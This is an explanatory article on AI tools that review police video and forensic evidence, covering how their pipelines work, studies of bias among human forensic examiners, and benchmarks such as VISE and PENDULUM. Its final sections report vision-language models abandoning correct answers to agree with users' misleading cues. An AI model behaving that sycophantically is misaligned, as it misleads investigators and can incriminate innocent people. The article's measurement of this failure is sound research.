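# AI-assisted review of video and forensic evidence under investigator confirmation bias

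## How AI is used to review video and forensic evidence

Suppose a detective investigating a stabbing outside a bar has a suspect and forty hours of footage from shop cameras, a doorbell and the first responding officers' body cameras. She loads the footage into a video-analysis tool and types, "When does he draw the knife?" A minute later, the tool returns a timestamp, a short clip and a sentence describing what the man is doing with his hands. In asking the question, she assumed that the man in the clip is her suspect and that he drew a knife, and she has not yet checked either assumption against the footage.

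Police forces, insurers and lawyers increasingly use AI software to search and describe recordings, compare faces and objects against databases, and read the phone data and documents in the rest of a case. Most people who use it already have some idea of what happened. That idea can affect the analysis through the wording of a question, the choice of footage, the documents submitted with it, and how much the reader trusts the output.

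Police use software to review video because there is too much for people to watch. Police in St. Paul, Minnesota, recorded 142,767 body-camera videos in the first three months of 2026, about 26,630 hours, according to the City of St. Paul's *Q1 2026 BWCRC Report* (2026). Watching it all once at normal speed would keep about fifty people busy full time for those three months. Real review is slower because reviewers pause, rewind and take notes. R Street Institute's *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras*, a think-tank study, cites a Virginia working group that wanted one extra salaried post for every 75 cameras. People therefore mostly watch footage after a complaint or before a trial, and the rest is stored unwatched.

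The British government's launch announcement for its national police AI centre, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, cites a kidnapping case in which 800 hours of footage took three hours to review and the suspect pleaded guilty early. The College of Policing's *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools* (2026) notes that forces' own evaluations mostly suggest productivity gains, but that police still need more robust evidence of the tools' impact.

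### What the tools do

The simplest tools make footage searchable. The sheriff's office in Spokane County, Washington, has a federal grant of almost $1 million for a system that flags arrests, pursuits, uses of force and medical calls. A supervisor can type "step out of the vehicle" and go straight to that moment, according to R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026). Flock, which runs licence-plate cameras for police, offers a tool named OS Investigate. Constantin's *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (2026) relays a WIRED finding that officers can use it to look for people by how they move around, without starting from a plate, name or crime.

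A timeline helps a reviewer who isn't looking for anything specific. Srbinovska, Martin and colleagues (2026) developed one with the police department in Rochester, New York, and describe it in *Visual Timelines of Police Encounters in Body-Worn Camera Footage*. Their software cuts each recording into ten-second windows and labels each window by setting (patrol vehicle, outdoors, indoors) and amount of movement. If the picture is too dark or blurred to judge, the label records that. Human annotators found about a fifth of their sample too dark or blurred to judge.

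Some tools go further and answer questions in writing. OmniEye, a newer system from the same Rochester collaboration, lets an officer ask about body-camera footage in ordinary language and links each answer to the thirty-second video segments it is based on. It also compiles incident timelines and debrief reports. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department is introducing the system in stages and does not yet use it daily. JusticeText, a tool for defence lawyers, turns recordings into searchable text, flags moments such as arrests and Miranda warnings (the notice of rights that US police give before questioning someone in custody), and answers typed questions. The company told the R Street Institute that 70 public defender offices use it regularly.

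Comparison tools measure how similar one item is to everything in a database and return the closest matches. Fingerprint systems have done this for decades. The software ranks stored prints by their similarity to a mark from the scene, and a human examiner compares the top candidates. Police in Edmonton, Canada, ran a trial until the end of 2025 that compared faces from body cameras with a watchlist of about 7,000 people, but officers did not receive live alerts. The British government plans tools to identify suspects from CCTV, doorbell and phone footage (Horton, 2026, *Government's £140 million investment signals new era of AI-enabled policing*).

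The same method works on objects. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) describes KnifeHunter, which compares an officer's photograph of a seized knife with a catalogue of 543 types and ranks the matches. Forces across the UK have used it, though nobody has measured its accuracy in the field. Officers don't type a question into KnifeHunter, so a theory of the case has fewer ways to influence the result, but it can still affect which photograph they upload and which match they accept.

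Many investigations involve more material from phones and case files than from video. Cellebrite, best known for software that extracts data from phones, released a tool named Genesis to public agencies in June 2026 and to companies in August, according to a press release in Police Magazine, *Cellebrite Genesis for Enterprise Now Generally Available* (2026). Investigators can use it to ask questions about their digital evidence and to decode raw databases, according to a Cellebrite employee in Forensic Focus' *Agentic AI For Digital Investigations* (2026). Veritone Assess reviews case files. The trade-magazine review *OFFICER Labs* (2026) describes it as reading more than 2,000 documents, including criminal histories, and listing discrepancies, gaps and remaining tasks.

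British police are about to use AI much more to review evidence. Officers in England and Wales currently write a summary of every file that could be relevant to an investigation, and an average fraud case contains over four million documents. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* (July 2026) sets out pilots of AI-written summaries, with the aim of using them in all forces in 2027.

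AI is also used to write police reports. Axon, the dominant maker of body cameras, sells Draft One, which, according to Techdirt, transcribes a camera's audio and drafts the officer's report from it. The prosecutor's office for King County, which includes Seattle, refuses reports that officers wrote with AI help, because they make it hard to tell the software's text from the officer's testimony.

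### From footage and a question to an answer

Most tools that answer questions about video use a *vision-language model*, an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. OmniEye is a convenient example because its designers have published its settings.

The software first cuts a recording into thirty-second windows, each overlapping the next by five seconds, and takes the sound and one frame per second from each window. Body cameras record about thirty frames a second, so the model gets roughly one frame in thirty and can miss a hand movement that lasts half a second.

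Next, the model divides each frame into small patches and converts each patch into a vector, or list of numbers. It does much the same with short slices of sound. It also converts the typed question and any standing instructions from the tool's designers into vectors, one piece of a word at a time. (OmniEye's instructions tell the model to assert only what it can see or hear and to mark anything else as not determinable.) All these vectors form one long sequence.

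From that sequence the model calculates how probable each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until the answer is complete. Write F for the frames, A for the audio, I for the instructions, Q for the question and w₁ … wₙ for the words of the answer. Then:

P(w₁ … wₙ | F, A, I, Q) = ∏ₜ P(wₜ | F, A, I, Q, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers (A) depend on both the footage (F) and the question (Q), so changing Q while keeping F and A the same will generally change them. Training teaches a model to rely on the images when a question is about the images, and a good model can reply "there is no knife" to a question that presupposes one. But nothing in the calculation marks the footage as evidence and the question as only a request for information. Wording presumably can have more influence when the picture is poor, and body-camera footage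 is hard for models to interpret. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that even the best models it tested, such as Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro, struggled to recognise a drawn weapon.

When a recording arrives, OmniEye's model describes every window of the footage, and the software stores the descriptions. This is a *question-free pass*, an analysis of all the footage that the system makes and stores before the model receives any question or theory of the case. When an officer later types a question, the software searches the stored descriptions for likely windows and runs the model on those again, this time with the question in the prompt. Keita and colleagues give two reasons for the second look. A description written without a question may omit what the officer wants to know, and because the system may cite only windows it has just re-examined, it cannot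 cite footage it never checked for that question.

In one worked example, a reviewer asks whether any officer drew a firearm during a shift. The software filters for windows that the first pass tagged as showing a drawn weapon and searches for words such as *gun*, *holster* and *pointed*. Suppose it finds nine windows. The model re-examines the six highest-ranked, the limit for one question, using a prompt that asks specifically whether a firearm is drawn and by whom. It answers yes for four, no for one and unsure for one, and the reviewer gets an answer with four citations, each linked to its clip. The reviewer's question therefore affects both which windows are chosen and the prompt used to re-examine them. The model does not re-examine the other three candidates or any window in which the first pass missed the gun.

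Software can also generate the questions. *BodyCam-VQA* (Gupta, Alex and colleagues, 2026), a project by Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Axon, uses software that writes a first summary of a one-minute clip, generates questions from it, puts them to the model along with the video, and merges the answers into a fuller description. For one clip, the first summary described an officer chasing a man, firing a Taser and struggling with him against a parked car. The generated questions included how long the grapple lasted and whether other officers were present. In the model's answers, the grapple lasted about twenty seconds, and sounds and brief glimpses "imply" several officers. The final description includes an "intense 20-second struggle", and the same cues now "confirm" the other officers. The designers wanted to draw out details like these, and the details may well be right, but the inference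 about other officers became a confirmation without any new footage.

### Who asks

Detectives, claims handlers and lawyers may use the same kind of AI tool on the same recording for quite different purposes. A detective wants to identify a suspect or rule one out, and often already has a name by the time she is searching forty hours of video. An insurer's claims handler needs grounds to pay or refuse a claim, and may have dashcam footage of a collision or surveillance of a claimant who reports a bad back. The handler will think to ask whether the claimant lifts anything heavy before asking what he does that afternoon.

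More than 80 percent of US criminal cases now involve video, according to the R Street Institute, and the lawyers who review it want support for one side. Defence lawyers use JusticeText to look for false promises of leniency in interrogations and for contradictions in witnesses' testimony. A prosecutor searching the same interrogation would more likely look for an admission. This is proper, since each side expects the other to look for opposing evidence. A detective reviewing video during an investigation does not yet have an opposing side doing the same.

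Reviewers' expectations affect what they see in a recording, even when nobody is trying to win. In an informal session in Rochester, police reviewers thinking about tactics saw nothing in common between two recordings. Others thinking about procedure and liability saw two traffic stops in which an uncooperative driver at first refused to get out of the car. Keita and colleagues thought both readings were right.

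People who build these systems generally want a human to make the final judgement. Max Gonzalez Saez-Diez of the EgoPolice project told Princeton Engineering that a model might flag a fight or a gun, but that working out who is to blame is "a human problem, not a technical one." Human judgement has well-known weaknesses, though, and the models have some similar ones.

### The basic terms

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek, notice and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. For example, a detective might review footage from the camera outside her suspect's flat but never request footage from the camera at the other end of the street. Confirmation bias is an old problem in police work. Milne and May, who study investigative interviewing, cite John Baldwin's 1992 study of over 600 police interviews in England and Wales, in which officers routinely tried to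 confirm their assumptions.

*Contextual bias* is a change in an examiner's judgement caused by case information that has no bearing on the item examined. For example, a fingerprint examiner might hear that the suspect has a burglary record and then call a smudged print a match when she would otherwise have called it inconclusive. The record may matter to the case, but it does not help her read the ridges. Contextual bias can occur even when the examiner does not want a particular outcome, which is one reason to distinguish it from confirmation bias, though the two often occur together.

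*Automation bias* means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants. The R Street Institute gives the example of a Tennessee woman who spent five months in jail in 2025 because a wrong facial match linked her to frauds in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with what the user says or seems to want, even when the evidence contradicts it. For example, a model reports that a man in a video is holding a phone, the detective types "I'm fairly sure that's a knife", and the model changes its answer to agree with her, although the frames are the same.

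A *leading question* states or implies the answer the asker expects, as "When does he draw the knife?" does. A *neutral question*, such as "What, if anything, is in his hands?", implies no particular answer. Leading questions are easy to ask without noticing. Srbinovska and colleagues give "when does a foot pursuit begin" as an example of an ordinary query a reviewer might ask about body-camera footage. It is harmless if everyone knows there was a pursuit, but leading if that is in dispute. Interviewers learn to avoid leading questions because they can distort a witness's memory, perhaps permanently. Questions don't alter a recording, so a second person can ask the neutral question about the same footage and compare the two answers.

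## How case information changes what human examiners see

Because a fingerprint or a recording stays the same however many people look at it, researchers can show one item to several examiners, or to the same examiner twice, and change only the accompanying case information to see whether the answer changes. In experiments with fingerprints, DNA, hard drives, faces and psychiatric case files, some answers changed nearly every time. The examiners worked without AI, but a detective who compares a clip with her suspect's photograph does much the same job, usually with less training and knowing the whole case.

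### The Mayfield error

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish police recovered fingerprints from a bag of detonators, and the FBI searched for them in its database. For one print, the search produced 20 possible matches. Two examiners and a unit chief concluded that the print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon, and other experts confirmed the match. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison had ruled Mayfield out. The FBI disputed this and sent an examiner to Madrid to defend the match. Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May and held him in secret for two weeks, until the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man.

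*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, traces how examiners wrongly matched Mayfield's print to the one from Madrid. The two prints were alike, which is less of a coincidence in a large database, because the more prints it holds, the closer its best wrong candidate will be. After finding real similarities, the examiners began to see more in the unclear parts of the Madrid print because they were using Mayfield's print as a guide. The Inspector General called this "circular reasoning". The examiners also passed over what he called "important differences" between the prints, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI's Sloppy Work* (2006).

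Mayfield had converted to Islam and had once represented a terrorism defendant. According to the Washington Post's *Report links lawyer's religion to FBI's zeal* (2006), the Inspector General concluded that his religion "was not the sole or primary cause" of the mistaken match but did make the bureau more reluctant to reconsider it. The FBI's knowledge of his background therefore seems to have been most harmful after the first mistake, when the Spanish result should have led the bureau to re-examine the match.

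### Fingerprint examiners and their own old cases

Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, was planning to test whether a story about a case could change an examiner's mind. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, David Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory, was certain that it couldn't and urged Dror not to waste his time, but they ran the test together.

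In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners had agreed to be tested at some point in the next 12 months, without knowing when. The researchers took from the archives a pair of prints that each examiner had called a definite match in 2000. Two outside experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then handed each examiner the old pair, said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and asked for an opinion. Each examiner was told to ignore the background and judge only the prints.

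One examiner again called the pair a match. Three now called it a definite non-match, and the fifth found too little information to decide.

Chance is a poor explanation for the reversals among Dror's examiners, even with only five people. Examiners do make mistakes and contradict themselves. In one test they wrongly excluded 7.5 percent of matching pairs, which is partly why Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues later retested 72 examiners on prints they had judged about seven months before. But even if each of Dror's examiners had a one-in-five chance of abandoning an old match without hearing any story, which is a generous assumption, the probability that at least four of the five would do so is 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵, or about 0.7 percent. The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary casework, because the story was about as strong as a story can be. It told the examiners, in effect, that the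 right answer was "no match".

Dror and Charlton used more routine stories in a second experiment, also from 2006. Six examiners each received eight pairs from their own past cases, four they had called matches and four they had excluded, with hard and easy pairs in both groups. Half the pairs came with no story, and the rest came with a detail such as a confession, which suggested a match, or an alibi, which suggested an exclusion. Six of the 48 new decisions contradicted the examiners' earlier ones.

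Later papers usually quote a larger figure. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, for example, reports that examiners changed 17 percent of their earlier judgements after hearing a story about the case, or four of 24 decisions. But they also changed two of the 24 decisions that came without a story, or 8 percent, and chance could easily produce a difference of two decisions. The details of the six changes are more suggestive. Five involved pairs that the examiners had originally rated as difficult. In the sixth, an examiner changed an easy match to an exclusion after hearing a story that pointed to exclusion. Two examiners changed nothing and one changed three decisions, so examiners may differ a good deal in how easily a story, or simply judging the same pair again, changes their decisions.

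### DNA, hard drives and faces

DNA analysis leaves little room for opinion when the sample is good and comes from one person. A mixture, which contains DNA from several people, is harder to interpret. The laboratory instrument produces a chart of peaks, and the analyst has to decide which peaks are real, which belong together and whether a suspect's could be among them.

Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, used a DNA mixture from a gang rape in the US state of Georgia. One of the attackers had named other men in return for a lighter sentence, but state law required corroboration before a court could hear his testimony. The analysts in the case provided it by concluding that one of the men he named, Kerry Robinson, "cannot be excluded" as a contributor to the mixture. The DNA evidence helped to convict Robinson, according to *Fallible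 DNA evidence can mean prison or freedom* (Your Expert Witness).

The researchers gave 17 analysts in one accredited government laboratory the same charts, along with the DNA profiles of the victim and three suspects. They included the technical details that the original analysts had but left out the other information about the case. Twelve of the 17 excluded Robinson, four called the result inconclusive, and one agreed with the original conclusion.

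The 17 analysts disagreed although they all worked in one laboratory under the same guidelines, so the interpretation of this mixture was clearly subjective. It is harder to establish whether the plea deal influenced the original analysts. Dror and Hampikian had no second group who saw the same charts and knew about the deal, and the original analysts may simply have had different habits. Results for mixtures also vary a lot between laboratories. When John Butler of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sent identical mixture data to many of them, their estimates of the chance that a random person would fit the profile ranged from 1 in 434,600 to about 1 in a quadrillion. Dror and Hampikian say only that the context "appears" to have influenced the result and that real casework makes firm conclusions difficult.

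Examining a hard drive is more like reviewing forty hours of footage, because the examiner has to find the evidence before interpreting it. In 2021, Nina Sunde of the Norwegian Police University College and Dror ran an experiment with 53 digital forensic examiners from eight countries. According to The Justice Gap's *Digital forensic evidence relied upon in court is prone to 'bias and error'*, each examiner received the same 3-gigabyte file from a computer and had four to five hours to analyse it and write a report. All of them knew that someone had leaked confidential information. One group heard nothing else. A second heard that the suspect had confessed, a third that she had sided with the workers in a wage dispute, and a fourth that the police thought someone had framed her.

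Sunde and Dror then checked how many of 11 traces, such as emails, chats and documents, each examiner had found. Nobody found all 11, and two-thirds found between five and eight. The examiners who heard that the suspect might be innocent found the fewest, and those who heard about the wage dispute found significantly more. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that the examiners who heard about a confession did about as well as those who heard no story.

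The confession did not have the largest effect, so a stronger story does not always produce a stronger bias. Perhaps examiners who know of a confession see little need to search further, while those who know of a possible motive look for evidence of it, but the experiment did not test that. Examiners who heard the same story also agreed poorly with one another. The best group scored 0.51 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and anything below 0.667 counts as inadequate. Still, the result for the innocence group is worrying for video review, because a wrong description of a clip can be checked against the clip, but a report does not normally list the clips that the reviewer never found.

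Of these tasks, recognising faces on surveillance footage is the closest to what police do with video every day. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, recruited 195 members of the public online and showed each of them 36 clips, about five seconds long, of a man walking down a corridor. After each clip, participants read that a "super-recogniser", a person with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, had judged the next photograph to match the man in the clip, had judged it not to match, or had not seen it. The super-recogniser was fictional. Participants then saw the photograph and decided whether it showed the man from the clip. Half the photographs did, and half showed a lookalike.

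| Statement before the photograph | Correct when it was the same man | Correct when it was a different man |
|---|---|---|
| "Match" | 84% | 76% |
| "No match" | 76% | 83% |
| No verdict | 82% | 79% |

Participants who read a wrong statement made errors on about 24 percent of photographs, compared with about 17 percent for those who read a correct one. The effect is real but far smaller than the one in the Madrid experiment. The evidence is least certain for the error that would put an innocent person at risk. When the photograph showed a different man, a false "match" statement lowered accuracy from 79 percent with no verdict to 76 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. False "no match" statements did clearer harm. Participants who read one failed more often to recognise the right man, took longer to answer and felt less confident. Other researchers have found that invented results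 from face-recognition software sway people in a similar way.

### The side that pays

The examiners in these experiments had no stake in the answer, but experts for insurers and litigators usually have a client. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and their colleagues tested how having a client affects an expert's judgment.

*Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which researchers offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on the tests used to evaluate sexually violent offenders. In the United States, these evaluations help courts decide whether to keep an offender confined after his sentence ends. In exchange for the workshop, the experts agreed to do some paid consulting afterwards. The researchers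 told some experts that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence, but all 108 who took part scored the same four offenders from the same files.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defense. The largest gap between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert roughly seven times in ten, compared with five in ten if there were no bias. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes a much wider gap on the more subjective of the two scoring instruments.

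The researchers chose which side each expert believed they were working for, so the gap cannot come from lawyers picking experts who already agree with them. In real litigation, lawyers do pick their experts, which presumably widens the gap. The experts in the study also had no reason to doubt their own objectivity. Murrie told Pacific Standard, in *Bias in the Court*, that people talk about hired guns, "but nobody thinks they're the hired gun, right?"

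An engineer who reconstructs a collision for an insurer also works for one side of a dispute, as does an investigator who watches surveillance video of a man claiming for a back injury. Murrie and his colleagues tested neither, but deciding whether the man lifts a box "easily" or "with effort" takes the kind of judgement on which their two groups differed most.

### Ambiguous evidence and early exposure

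Case information has the most influence when the evidence is unclear. Before testing professionals, Dror's group had university students compare pairs of fingerprints in emotional and neutral contexts. The emotional context made the students more likely to see a match, but only when the prints were ambiguous. The changes in Dror and Charlton's second experiment fit this pattern, since nearly all involved difficult pairs.

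Some made-up numbers help to explain why. The strength of a fingerprint comparison can be expressed as a *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true (the suspect left the mark) than if its rival is (someone else did). Multiplying the odds before the comparison by this ratio gives the odds after it:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an examiner starts from even odds that the suspect left a print, and reports a match only when the odds reach 1,000 to 1. A smudged print with a likelihood ratio of 200 takes her to 200 to 1, so she reports it as inconclusive. Now suppose she hears that the suspect has confessed and, without meaning to, starts from 10 to 1. The same print takes her to 2,000 to 1, and she reports a match. With a sharp print and a likelihood ratio of a million, she would report a match either way.

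It is rational for a fingerprint examiner to take a suspect's confession into account. The problem arises when a jury hears about the confession and the match and treats them as independent evidence. The confession then counts twice, and if it was false, it has produced the match that seems to confirm it. Curley and colleagues, following the psychologist and lawyer William Thompson, make the same point about a second facial examiner who already knows the first one's answer. Her agreement may well be correct, but it adds less evidence than it appears to.

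Curley and colleagues also tested ambiguity directly by showing half their participants the clips at a much lower resolution. Blurring lowered average accuracy from 82 to 78 percent, but the statements influenced both groups about equally. This is weak evidence against the idea that clear footage protects viewers from such influence, because the two sets of clips may have been too similar in difficulty to show a difference.

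The timing of the information probably matters too. The Mayfield examiners could see his clear print while they were still working out what the smudged one showed. Larry Miller found something similar in a 1987 experiment with 14 hair examiners. In half the tests, examiners compared a human hair from a crime scene with one from a single suspect, as they would in normal casework. In the other half, they compared it with hairs from five people. The crime-scene hair never came from any of the people tested. Examiners wrongly declared a match in about 30 percent of the single-suspect tests and about 4 percent of the five-person tests. If similarity alone had caused the errors, the five-person tests should have produced more false matches, because they offered more chances of a lookalike. Being given only one suspect's hair seems to have led the examiners to expect a match.

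None of these researchers gave the same fact to some examiners early and to others late, so the argument against early exposure rests mostly on the Mayfield case and the reasoning above. That reasoning is the basis for *sequential unmasking*, a procedure in which examiners record what they see in the evidence before they receive any information about the suspect.

### Experience and good intentions

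Many practitioners expect training and good faith to protect them from bias. *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (DiCiro and Sreenivasan, 2025) discusses six such beliefs that Dror has collected, including that only dishonest or incompetent people are biased, that experts are immune, and that instruments and algorithms remove bias.

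They argue that the experience that makes an expert fast also makes her vulnerable to bias, because she looks for what she has learned to expect. They imagine an evaluator who has examined thousands of people for faked mental illness. Everyone she has seen who reported both seeing and feeling a hallucination was faking, so when a patient reports this, she may not think of alcohol withdrawal, which can cause such hallucinations. Experience would correct such habits if she regularly learned which of her answers were wrong, but forensic experts rarely do. The FBI learned of its mistake about Mayfield only because Spanish police were working on the same fingerprint.

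Examiners who try to ignore case information can still be swayed by it. Dror's five examiners were explicitly told to ignore the Madrid story, and four of them changed their answers. It is hard to discount an influence you can't feel. People also tend to notice bias in colleagues more readily than in themselves, so they have little reason to adopt precautions.

However, the argument that skill offers no protection is stronger than the evidence for it. Curley and colleagues gave their participants a standard test of face memory and found that high scorers were swayed as much as low scorers. But only one of the 195 scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser, and the test scores didn't predict accuracy in the main task either, so the study was unlikely to detect a protective effect. Some people do resist being swayed. One examiner in the Madrid experiment stuck to the original match,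 which Dror and colleagues took as a sign that greater objectivity is possible, but nobody has shown how to identify such people in advance.

### Objections, and the dispute over pathologists

The fingerprint experiments had only five and six participants. Dror and colleagues argued that if they had tested ten times as many and none of the others had changed their minds, about a tenth of examiners would still have proved susceptible. This is a fair reply to the claim that bias never happens, but neither these experiments nor the others show how often bias changes the result in an ordinary case. Dror is also an author of most of the best-known experiments, but the findings don't depend on him. Miller, Murrie and Curley worked separately, and a 2019 review by Cooper and Meterko, which Curley and colleagues cite, counted 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that showed an influence of confirmation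 bias.

Artificial tasks weaken some experiments more than others. Curley's participants were members of the public at home, with nothing at stake, and had to remember a face, whereas a laboratory examiner can compare two images side by side and go back to the footage as often as she likes. The Madrid experiment avoids this weakness because its examiners thought they were doing their normal work.

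The most heated argument has been over forensic pathologists, the doctors who determine how people died. *Cognitive bias in forensic pathology decisions* (Dror, Judy Melinek and five colleagues, 2021) examined ten years of Nevada death certificates for children under six and found that pathologists were more likely to rule a death a homicide rather than an accident when the child was Black. The researchers then gave 133 pathologists identical medical findings about a dead child, described either as Black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend or as white and in the care of a grandmother. The pathologists leaned more towards homicide when the child was Black and had been in the boyfriend's care.

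Many pathologists objected strongly. The two versions changed both the child's race and the caregiver, so the experiment can't show which made the difference. The critics also argued that it is legitimate to consider who was looking after a child. A skull fracture may look the same after a fall and after a blow, and a pathologist who has to choose between accident and homicide needs to know the circumstances. Dror's side replied that the medical findings were identical in both versions, and that statistics about boyfriends don't show how this particular child died. If pathologists rely on such statistics, their rulings become part of the data, and the next pathologist will see more support for the same expectation.

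The critics are right that the design can't isolate an effect of race. The two sides' disagreement about the caregiver is mostly about what a pathologist's opinion is for. The circumstances belong in the opinion if it is meant to be the best overall judgement of what happened, but if a court will weigh it alongside the circumstances as separate evidence, including them counts them twice.

The same disagreement exists in the other disciplines. Defenders of context have long argued that examiners who know more will be right more often, and sometimes they are: in Curley's experiment, a true "no match" statement made people more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* summarises Thompson's test of the argument, which used a mathematical model of how examiners reach decisions. In the model, irrelevant information leads examiners to demand less evidence before they declare a match. Even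 a small reduction can markedly increase the risk that a court convicts an innocent person.

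## How a leading question changes what a model reports

Dror and his colleagues kept the fingerprints the same and changed the story that came with them. Researchers can test an AI model the same way, and more easily, because a model doesn't remember its last answer when it starts a new session. They show it a clip and ask a neutral question, then ask again in a new session with a misleading remark added. They need the neutral answer for comparison because a model that cannot tell a phone from a knife will often get the leading question wrong too, and the wording may not be the cause.

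### Accuracy when nobody leads the model

Even the best models struggled to recognise a drawn weapon in EgoPolice, a test made up of 185 hours of public body-camera footage from police in Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia. According to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, 33 students labelled clips lasting one second, ten seconds or a minute for whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical aid. Gonzalez Saez-Diez and colleagues then tested 12 models on the footage, partly with multiple-choice questions. The most accurate models correctly identified what was happening in about 77 percent of one-minute clips, and the least accurate in 11 percent.

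The best-known models in that test, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, came out in 2025, so newer ones may well do better. The researchers did not test the specialised products that police forces buy. Jihoon Chung, who helped build EgoPolice, told Princeton Engineering that even 95 percent accuracy would be too low for real use.

Mustafa and Husain tested models from 2026 on UKBWV-27, a set of 27 body-camera recordings from 16 British police forces, 118 minutes in all. Each system had to list the events in a recording, such as a handcuffing or the use of a Taser, with start and end times. It also had to transcribe the speech and label each line as coming from an officer, a member of the public or someone else. A reported event matched a real one if it had the right label, from a list of 16, and roughly the right time. The event score, known as F1, penalises both missed events and wrong ones:

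F1 = 2 × matches / (events reported + events in the recording)

If a recording contains ten events and a system reports ten, six of which match, it scores 60 out of 100. Mustafa and Husain's own system scored highest of the four, at 63.1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60.6, and the weakest system scored 49.7.

A missed or badly timed event may slow a reviewer down, while an invented one can end up in a police report. Mustafa and Husain used another AI model to check every reported event against the recording. It classified 13.6 percent of the best system's events as unsupported, and 29.5 percent of the weakest system's. It agreed with human judges on 96 of 100 sampled events. The best system also missed 27.7 percent of utterances or assigned them to the wrong speaker.

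Twenty-seven recordings are too few for firm conclusions, and 24 of them came from news outlets, which favour dramatic incidents. Some of the clips may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate their scores. On the three recordings with mostly shouting or crowd noise, the best system's event score fell to 49.7.

A good system may be wrong about one in seven of the events it reports, even when nobody has suggested an answer. These errors can favour either side of a case, but a leading question can push them towards the investigator's theory.

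### The flip rate

Researchers usually measure that push with the *flip rate*, the share of initially correct answers that a model changes to wrong ones after a misleading prompt. Zhou, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery in Motion*, use it under another name in VISE, a test of video models:

flip rate = N(correct → incorrect) / N(correct)

Suppose a detective's software answers 100 neutral questions about the footage from outside the bar and gets 80 right. A tester then follows every answer with a misleading remark, and the software changes 12 of its 80 correct answers to wrong ones. The flip rate is 12/80, or 15 percent. If the other 20 answers stay wrong, accuracy falls from 80 to 68 percent.

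The flip rate formula ignores the 20 questions that the model got wrong at the start, which makes sense for measuring how easily someone can mislead it. But a low flip rate doesn't help if the model called a phone a knife in its first answer and the detective wanted it to be a knife. A model can also get a low flip rate by never changing its answers. Zhou and colleagues therefore also measure the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrects when the user is right. If the model corrects 10 of the 20 wrong answers, that share is 50 percent. A model that ignores everything the user says scores zero on both measures.

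A model that picks its words partly at random will change some answers even without pressure, as Dror and Charlton's examiners did. A careful tester asks the neutral question twice and counts how many answers change.

Rahman, Anwar and colleagues (2025), in *PENDULUM*, went a step further and measured the effect of true hints as well as false ones. They wrote 2,003 questions about 751 images and asked each question neutrally, with a correct hint and with an incorrect one. One image shows three soccer players. Two small models, Llama 3.2 11B and Janus-Pro 7B, counted three when asked neutrally and two when the user mentioned two players. Rahman and colleagues add up the changes in accuracy in both directions and call the total the *swing*:

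swing = |accuracy with true hint − neutral accuracy| + |accuracy with false hint − neutral accuracy|

If the model in the bar example gets 80 percent right when asked neutrally, 90 percent with true hints and 68 percent with false ones, its swing is 22 points. The ten points gained from true hints add no support to a detective's theory, because those extra correct answers came from her. If her theories are usually right, though, she would find the model impressively accurate.

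The models in PENDULUM, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, varied widely in how much hints changed their answers. Many of the images were deliberately difficult, with camouflaged objects or confusing perspectives. Rahman and colleagues also divide the number of flips by all questions, including those the model first got wrong, so the 12 flips in the bar example would count as 12 percent instead of 15. Figures from different tests are therefore hard to compare.

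### Seven kinds of pressure on video models

VISE contains 367 videos and 6,367 multiple-choice questions. In six of its seven conditions, the model answers a question about a video and the user then replies. Depending on the condition, the user objects in a strong, moderate or suggestive tone, asks "Are you sure?", calls the right answer wrong, or calls a wrong answer right. In the seventh condition, which Zhou and colleagues call mimicry, the opening question already contains the misleading cue.

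Averaged over the seven, flip rates ranged from about 14 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to 52 percent for LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. Larger versions of the same model usually had lower flip rates. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a flip rate of 45 percent in its smallest version, 19 percent in the middle one and 15 percent in the largest.

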